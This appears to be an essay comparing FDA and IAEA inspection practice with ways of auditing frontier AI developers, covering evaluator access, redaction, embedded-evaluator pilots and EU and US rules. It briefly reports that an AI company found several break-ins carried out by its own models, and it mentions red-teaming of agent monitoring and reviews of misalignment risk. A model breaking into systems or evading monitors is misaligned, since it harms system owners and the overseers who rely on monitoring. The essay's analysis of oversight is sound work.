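In March 2020 the FDA paused most of its inspections. It carried out 1,671 drug inspections in fiscal year 2019 and 365 in fiscal year 2021, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. In India, which has more factories making drugs for the US market than any other foreign country, the number fell from 305 to nine.

To inspect remotely, the FDA relied mainly on written records. A 2012 law lets it demand records from drug manufacturers without visiting them. Before the pandemic, it had used this power instead of a visit for only ten sites, in areas with travel warnings. In fiscal year 2021, it carried out nearly 600 such reviews, asking for the documents an inspector would normally read at the factory.

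The FDA also sent requests about particular dangers. After tests found toxic methanol in hand sanitizer, it sent about 700 requests for records to see whether manufacturers were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 requests to makers of cough syrups and similar medicines after contaminated products were linked to more than 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children. Some companies answered poorly or not at all, and the FDA sent them warning letters or put them on a list that lets border staff detain their products. These requests worked well because the question was narrow and companies could be penalized for ignoring it.

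Broader requests caused more trouble. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed said companies found it hard to tell what the FDA wanted, and three said companies might send many records in the hope of including the right ones. Some investigators struggled with the volume, and others received the wrong documents. Companies also didn't know when a review had ended or whether they had passed until the FDA began sending them lists of deficiencies in mid-2021.

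Live video was much rarer. The FDA held nine video evaluations of drug factories in three years, all abroad and all connected with a company's request for approval or emergency authorisation. For factories in Asia, FDA staff had to work in the middle of the night. Thick walls and machinery interfered with the Wi-Fi. The company also controlled the camera, so investigators could see only what it showed them.

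The FDA had no power to demand a better view during a video tour, because video is voluntary. It can take action against a company that refuses to let an investigator on site photograph a machine, but not against one that refuses to point the tour's camera at the same machine.

This distinction also made the records reviews slower. Everyone in the industry whom GAO asked thought a phone call or video meeting would help, since it could settle in minutes what otherwise took several rounds of email. But a live conversation would have turned a compulsory review into a voluntary evaluation, which the company could decline, so investigators were reluctant to suggest a call or meeting.

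### What the FDA missed by staying away

GAO interviewed ten current and former investigators, and all of them preferred site visits except in limited circumstances. Ten people are too few to represent the whole workforce, and they might favour the method they know. But they had a personal reason to prefer working remotely, since the FDA had identified travel as one of the main reasons its investigators were leaving. FDA officials also said that remote assessments took about as long as inspections, excluding travel, and didn't let investigators fully assess how a factory worked.

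Some patients lost their sight to infections caused by contaminated eye drops. When the FDA inspected the factory, it found that staff had failed to follow procedures for preventing contamination. A records review could miss this kind of failure, because a company can send a good written procedure to an investigator abroad while its staff ignore it. Two of the seven foreign regulators GAO interviewed also said that working remotely kept them from seeing body language that might show someone was nervous.

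Nobody has measured how many problems the remote reviews missed. In fiscal year 2021, 30% of the FDA's site inspections led to its most serious classification, compared with 13% in 2019. The FDA was making fewer routine visits and concentrating on factories it already had reason to suspect, so the increase doesn't by itself show that problems grew while inspectors were away.

FDA officials credited the remote tools with uncovering side effects that companies had failed to report, and with showing whether companies had corrected problems from earlier inspections. Citeline's *FDA Avoided Half Of ANDA Pre-Approval Inspections During COVID* reports that over four quarters, alternative tools more than halved the number of pre-approval inspections needed for generic drugs. Pre-approval review is the easiest case for remote work, because the applicant wants a decision and the FDA can withhold approval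 until it is satisfied.

The FDA went back to on-site inspections for routine checks on products already on sale. In these checks, it now uses records mainly to decide whether to inspect, to prepare for an inspection, or to follow up a suspected violation. Remote assessments of food companies never counted towards the inspections that food-safety law requires, as FDA officials acknowledged in 2021. All six foreign regulators that had tried live video also cut back on it once they could travel.

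### The FDA's current rules

The FDA's power to demand records did not originally cover medical device makers, so the agency had to ask for their cooperation. A 2022 law extended the power to them and to sites involved in research that the FDA inspects. FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) announced final guidance that separates compulsory requests from voluntary ones more clearly and explains how the agency will obtain a company's consent to voluntary requests. The guidance also covers the conditions for giving the FDA live access to a company's data.

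The FDA issued a second guidance document in September 2025, on alternatives to pre-approval inspections. According to Mondaq's *FDA Final Guidance on Alternatives to Inspections Signals Evolving Approach*, the reasons for using these alternatives include an urgent public need, such as a drug shortage, and conditions that prevent travel. Records requests are compulsory, but live video is still voluntary, even though the FDA had asked for the power to require it in three successive budget requests.

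### Cameras, seals and inspectors at the IAEA

The IAEA was better prepared to work remotely because it had spent two decades installing its own equipment in nuclear facilities. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material and taking samples. Cameras, radiation monitors and tamper-revealing seals help show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

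IAEA (2021) reported that more than 1,600 data streams from 31 countries kept reaching its headquarters during the pandemic. The equipment that sent this data let the agency postpone some visits without losing track of nuclear material. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2021) says these systems were important at sites where the pandemic restricted or delayed inspectors' access.

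But remote monitoring covered only part of the work. According to IAEA figures, the agency remotely monitored 142 of the 1,321 facilities and other locations under safeguards in 2020. Installing, maintaining and supporting the equipment took 1,208 days of fieldwork in the year to June 2021. The IAEA's *Safeguards implementation during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) also notes that staff could verify seals only at headquarters in Vienna.

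The IAEA treated remote monitoring as a way to cover delays, never as a replacement for inspections in person. Its inspectors carried out 2,856 verifications in the field in 2020 and spent 2,362 days in quarantine to do so. The agency chartered aircraft for the first time, and some inspectors left without knowing how they would get home. Between March and November they inspected roughly as many facilities as in 2019.

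The agency's inspectors in Tokyo and Toronto had an easier time because they already lived in the countries they inspected. They helped the agency carry out 130 inspections in those nine months. AI companies that let evaluators work inside their offices may gain a similar advantage.

### What happened to surprise inspections

Checks that relied on surprise suffered most. Whitlock, Renis and colleagues (2021) explained in *Impact Of Covid-19 Restrictions On Implementation Of Random And Unannounced Safeguards Activities* that the agency could no longer keep its access unpredictable. An inspector who has to arrange a special flight and then quarantine for two weeks is unlikely to arrive unexpectedly.

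The IAEA values surprise because it discourages countries from diverting material or using a facility for undeclared purposes. For each country affected, it devised other checks to make up for the loss of surprise. Derrough (2021), in *Implementation of IAEA safeguards during the COVID-19 pandemic*, described the result as "a comparable level of safeguards effectiveness" to the years before. This is the agency's judgement of its own work, and it would be hard to test because a country that cheated successfully during those months would have left little sign of it.

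The FDA had a similar concern about its foreign inspections, which it used to announce in advance. In March 2022 it began a trial in India and China that compares visits announced at least eight weeks ahead with visits announced 72 hours ahead or less, sometimes under an hour. By May 2024 it had started 110 of the short-notice visits. Two early ones in India could not go ahead as planned because one company had gone out of business and another wasn't ready for inspection. The FDA also sends two investigators on these visits for safety, whereas it used to send mostly one. It expects the full evaluation to take several years, so the argument for short notice is still based more on reasoning than on results.

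### When the host can switch off the camera

Remote monitoring lasts only as long as the host allows it. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, which seriously affected the IAEA's monitoring there. The agency had to negotiate even to service its own cameras. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) described a last-minute agreement in September that let the agency do so and keep recording.

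In Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*, Erickson warned that inspectors who regain access to a facility may still be unable to establish what happened while they were away.

North Korea shows how little an inspector can learn entirely from outside. The IAEA had no access to the country's nuclear sites in 2021 but followed developments there with the information it had. Some facilities seemed to be idle and others active. *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the agency's annual report for that year, states that without access it could not confirm whether the facilities were operating or what they were for.

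Even in cooperative countries, it is easier to verify what a country has declared than to show that it has declared everything. For 2020, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. For another 103, it could conclude this only about the declared material. To reach the stronger conclusion, the IAEA needs an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and it must evaluate whether anything is missing from the country's declarations. Inspectors make some visits under this agreement with as little as two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*.

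### Choosing between a remote check and a visit

The IAEA could rely on remote evidence more than the FDA could, because much of its evidence came from instruments it had installed and sealed, while the FDA saw an inspected company's documents through that company's camera. For an AI audit, this suggests asking first who controls the evidence and then what the developer could change if it knew the auditor was coming.

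- **A remote check is enough** when the auditor can test the evidence against something the developer doesn't control. It is also a good way to find out where a visit would be most useful.
- **Someone has to go on site** when the answer depends on a physical object, such as a cable that bypasses a meter, or when the auditor needs to look around before knowing what to ask. People also have to install the instruments that make later remote checks trustworthy.
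- **The visit should be unannounced** when the developer could remove or hide the thing in question between the warning and the auditor's arrival.

How much notice an auditor can safely give depends on what the auditor is looking for. A developer would need days to remove a large number of servers, so an auditor who gave a few hours' notice could still catch the removal. Someone can delete files or logs in seconds, after the auditor arrives but before the inspection starts, so a surprise visit is less useful for checking them than a recording that was already running.

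An AI company has good reason to object to strangers arriving unannounced at a building that holds its models' weights. But it could vet the inspectors and agree on the rules months ahead, so that only the date was a surprise.

### Example: a dangerous-capability test

An evaluator testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack can do most of the work remotely. Like a drug company seeking approval, the developer may want the test to go ahead so that it can release the model.

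The developer could still supply a safer version of the model for the test, as it could with an enclave. If the model is on sale, the evaluator can put the same questions to the commercial version and compare the answers, using an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know is the evaluator's. The questions have to be ones that the product's filters would let through. This works like an unannounced inspection but needs no travel.

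A model that only the company's staff use has no customer accounts, so somebody should go on site and pick one of the servers that staff are using at the time. The developer should then compute the hash of the model files on that server while the auditor watches, and the auditor can compare it with the hash of the tested model.

### Example: a review of access logs

To find out who could reach a model's weights, the auditor should start with a narrow request, such as a list of every account that opened the weight files in the first two weeks of March, with times and machines. The FDA's experience suggests that asking for "all relevant security records" would produce many documents and several rounds of email. The agreement should also require the developer to answer questions live. Otherwise, the auditor could end up in the same position as the FDA's investigators.

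The developer could edit the logs, so the auditor should receive a copy of each entry as it occurs and investigate any gap as the IAEA would investigate a broken seal. Someone has to visit at least once to see where the copying happens and whether there is another way to reach the files. The equipment, like the IAEA's cameras, will also need maintenance visits.

The auditor can also test the log with a decoy file stored beside the weights. An employee opens the file at a time the auditor chooses, and the auditor checks remotely whether the log recorded it. The people who run the logs should not know the time in advance, but one senior person at the company should, so that the security team doesn't mistake the test for a break-in.

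### Example: a search for undeclared hardware

A search for undeclared chips depends more on being on site than any of the other checks. The auditor can use purchase records, electricity use and satellite images to decide where to look, but an AI data centre looks much like any other data centre from outside, so the auditor has to go in, preferably with no more than a day's notice.

Inside the building, the auditor doesn't have to open every rack. If 1% of the racks held chips missing from the developer's inventory, checking 300 racks at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor must choose the racks on the spot from all those in the building, because a sample taken from the inventory would leave out the ones holding unlisted chips. Afterwards, seals and cameras could show whether anyone had brought in more chips, which would make the next visit less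 urgent.

None of this helps if the chips are in a building the developer never mentioned. The IAEA can ask to visit such places only where a country has agreed to it. An auditor hired by an AI company could negotiate access to all of the company's sites, but the contract would not cover a warehouse that someone else owns. Only a government with the legal power to enter could search there.

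## Setting the terms that keep an outside evaluator independent

An outside evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show, unless a government has the power to enter. In a remote evaluation, the developer also runs the connection, so its staff can restrict, monitor or close it. MAX IV has the same power over its users, but a team that is cut off loses one experiment and can apply for more beamtime. Cutting off an audit may change its verdict. For example, an evaluator checking whether a model still has dangerous biology knowledge might lose access after asking the ordinary questions but before fine-tuning the model. The evaluator would then report finding nothing, although a few steps of training could have brought the knowledge back.

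The evaluator can lose the same evidence without any dishonesty. A security team may close a connection because of a false alarm, or an engineer may be too busy before a release to approve a request.

### What to agree before anyone logs in

The two sides should settle these points in advance:

- Scope: which models, records and staff the evaluator can use, and who decides on requests for more.
- Duration: how long the access lasts, and whether the evaluator gets back time lost to outages and slow approvals.
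- Revocation: who can end the access and why. A security team has to be able to close a connection at once, but someone with no stake in the release should decide whether to reopen it.
- Logging: what the developer records and who reads it. The logs that help catch a thief also show which weakness the evaluator is about to find, so the people who built the model shouldn't see them during the test.
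- Publication: whether the evaluator needs permission to publish, and how long the developer has to comment.
- Redaction: what the developer can remove from a report, and whether the evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing.
- Payment: who pays, and whether the evaluator could lose money or future work over a bad result.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required evaluators who tested models before release to get the company's written approval to publish. The confidential material included the answers of unreleased models and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator could not freely explain the restrictions to readers.

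OpenAI said it reviewed evaluators' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators published after such a review. It offered to pay all of them, though some declined. No payment depended on the results, but an evaluator who hoped for another contract would still have had a reason to soften criticism.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but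 can't veto the evaluators' reports.

Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some details would help malicious actors or competitors. METR can read those details and publish its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

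Amodei compared the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

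Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto partly addresses the criticism. The objection about revocation still applies, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. The social ties are harder to avoid because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and a rule against having friends at an AI company would probably exclude many of them. Evaluators could at least disclose these ties and keep the people who have them off that company's audit.

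### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of AI models).

Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

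| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees said | Own editorial control, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
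| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Telling readers what is missing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row clearly improves on OpenAI's earlier contracts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

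Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms. OpenAI decides on each request for more access. It also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

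The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. A developer's staff may use its most capable model for months before release, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about that period. The committee would still learn about it, so the arrangement depends on whether its members act on what they read.

Transluce's published terms don't cover who can end the pilot early or who at OpenAI can read the logs of Transluce's work. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides, so they should settle who can read the logs before they start.

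*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation of an unusual restriction on its interviews. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an engineer's candid remark can be used as evidence when Apollo can't establish it independently.

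METR's next assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and monitoring records. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which OpenAI gave two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, deep access for three weeks.

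Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems right. The work may make the models safer, but it isn't an audit, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI.

The four agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of an "employee-like" arrangement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research also found its access too narrow for a credible evaluation of this kind. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI understood the pilot to cover only "one part of one model's training".

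OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily and presents them as a first phase. Apollo Research was able to complain publicly less than three weeks after the announcement, so its right to describe the limits is already useful. But Apollo may still be unable to answer its original question by the end of the pilot.

### What readers can learn from a redacted report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller, private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

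The private version contained examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way of noticing. After the review, that reader knows the direction of the error but not its size, and can't check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

METR had agreed to this review before the new terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers know it only because METR was able to tell them.

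Anthropic removed much more from METR's next study, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

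Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because a competitor would like to know exactly how Anthropic had sped up its research. But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent other experts from examining it.

A small example shows how a true statement can mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

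METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which could also describe a factor of 1.2. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

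In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that hidden evidence is a particular problem in the field of AI risk, and that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's papers private and still apply public accounting rules, but an AI evaluator relies more on judgement, so outsiders need to see more of the evidence before they can trust the verdict.

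Companies won't publish everything, so evaluators should at least insist on stating whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes one sentence and reveals no secrets. It would be even more useful if evaluators added whether the missing evidence made them more or less worried.

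### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how that communication was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had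 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct. Either way, an agreement with an evaluator should name the employees who can talk to it and state what they can share and how. Employees would then know when they could talk safely, and the company could still act against someone who leaked secrets outside those channels. An evaluator should also ask to speak to staff without a manager present.

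### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

The European Union has the strongest legal power over access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

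These powers have applied since August 2026. In July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), but those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

Article 92 lets the Commission choose an evaluator the developer would not have picked. It does not give evaluators their own right to demand access. It also concerns the model, so it may not be enough for a search of a training cluster.

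Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for an evaluator and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

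In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

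So the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before those standards are ready. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the date would face political pressure but no fine under the Accord. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor but giving it very little access.

### A proposal for regular audits

In January 2026, before any of these arrangements, Brundage and colleagues described how regular audits could work. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

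The paper recommends that all frontier AI start at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, which matches the best current practice. It also recommends that the leading companies soon move up to the next level, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them.

Several of the proposals concern independence:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the AI industry.
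- Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions.
- The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted one.
- A nonprofit body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much as an American body oversees the auditors of listed companies.

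OpenAI's pilots already include some of these terms, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and sending the full report to an oversight committee. But the terms aren't standard across the pilots. Apollo Research and Transluce signed with OpenAI in the same month and got different rules, which makes their findings harder to compare.

One objection is cost, since an auditor needs skilled staff and a lot of computing. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. If the auditor refuses that payment, as Transluce did, it needs donors, who may not support enough auditors for every company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying. Developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes, so that no company can reward or punish its own auditor. Requiring the most demanding audits only of the leading companies would also keep the total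 cost down.

Companies also worry about confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such terms can persuade a company to open its records. They don't let the public see the evidence, however, which may be the harder problem for a company that wants to be believed.

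The demand on staff time is a burden, as the overworked instrument scientists at European research facilities found. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and Anthropic staff had to find answers to more than two dozen questions.

The work can also benefit the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. This is one case, but it suggests that preparing for an outside evaluator can reveal things a company has overlooked about itself.

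A company could also accept an audit and then ignore it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An agreement could require the developer to answer each major finding in writing before releasing the model.

### Could evaluators apply for access like synchrotron users?

For now, AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Synchrotrons choose their users through open calls, in which outside scientists rank written proposals. An AI company, or several together, could choose evaluators in a similar way, and the public call in the EU's code of practice is a small step toward this.

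An evaluator would propose a question and explain what access it needs. The developer's staff would check whether the test was feasible and safe, as beamline staff do. An outside panel would then rank the proposals. The panel could also judge whether another team could repeat the test, since Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators would have to publish a report before applying again. MAX IV similarly penalises users who don't file one.

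This would give less well-known groups a chance and make refusals visible. But a synchrotron's own management makes the final decision, and it wants the best experiments to succeed, whereas an AI developer might prefer the least demanding evaluations. The developer should be able to reject an evaluator over security or a conflict of interest, with written reasons, but not over the question the evaluator wants to investigate.

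The timing would also need to change, because Diamond usually takes up to twelve weeks from deadline to decision and some evaluators have had only about a week to test a new model. A panel could approve evaluators in advance and call on them when a model was ready. Panels that reward past work also favour groups that have already had access, so some places should go to newcomers. In such a small field, the panel would probably know most of the applicants, which brings back the problem of social ties.

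Peer review has a more basic weakness for audits, because it selects the most interesting proposals. A mineral can go unstudied at MAX IV without harm, but if nobody applies for the dull work of checking an AI company's access logs, a thief may go unnoticed. Competition therefore suits exploratory research on models better than routine checks, for which an accrediting body or a regulator should assign a qualified auditor.
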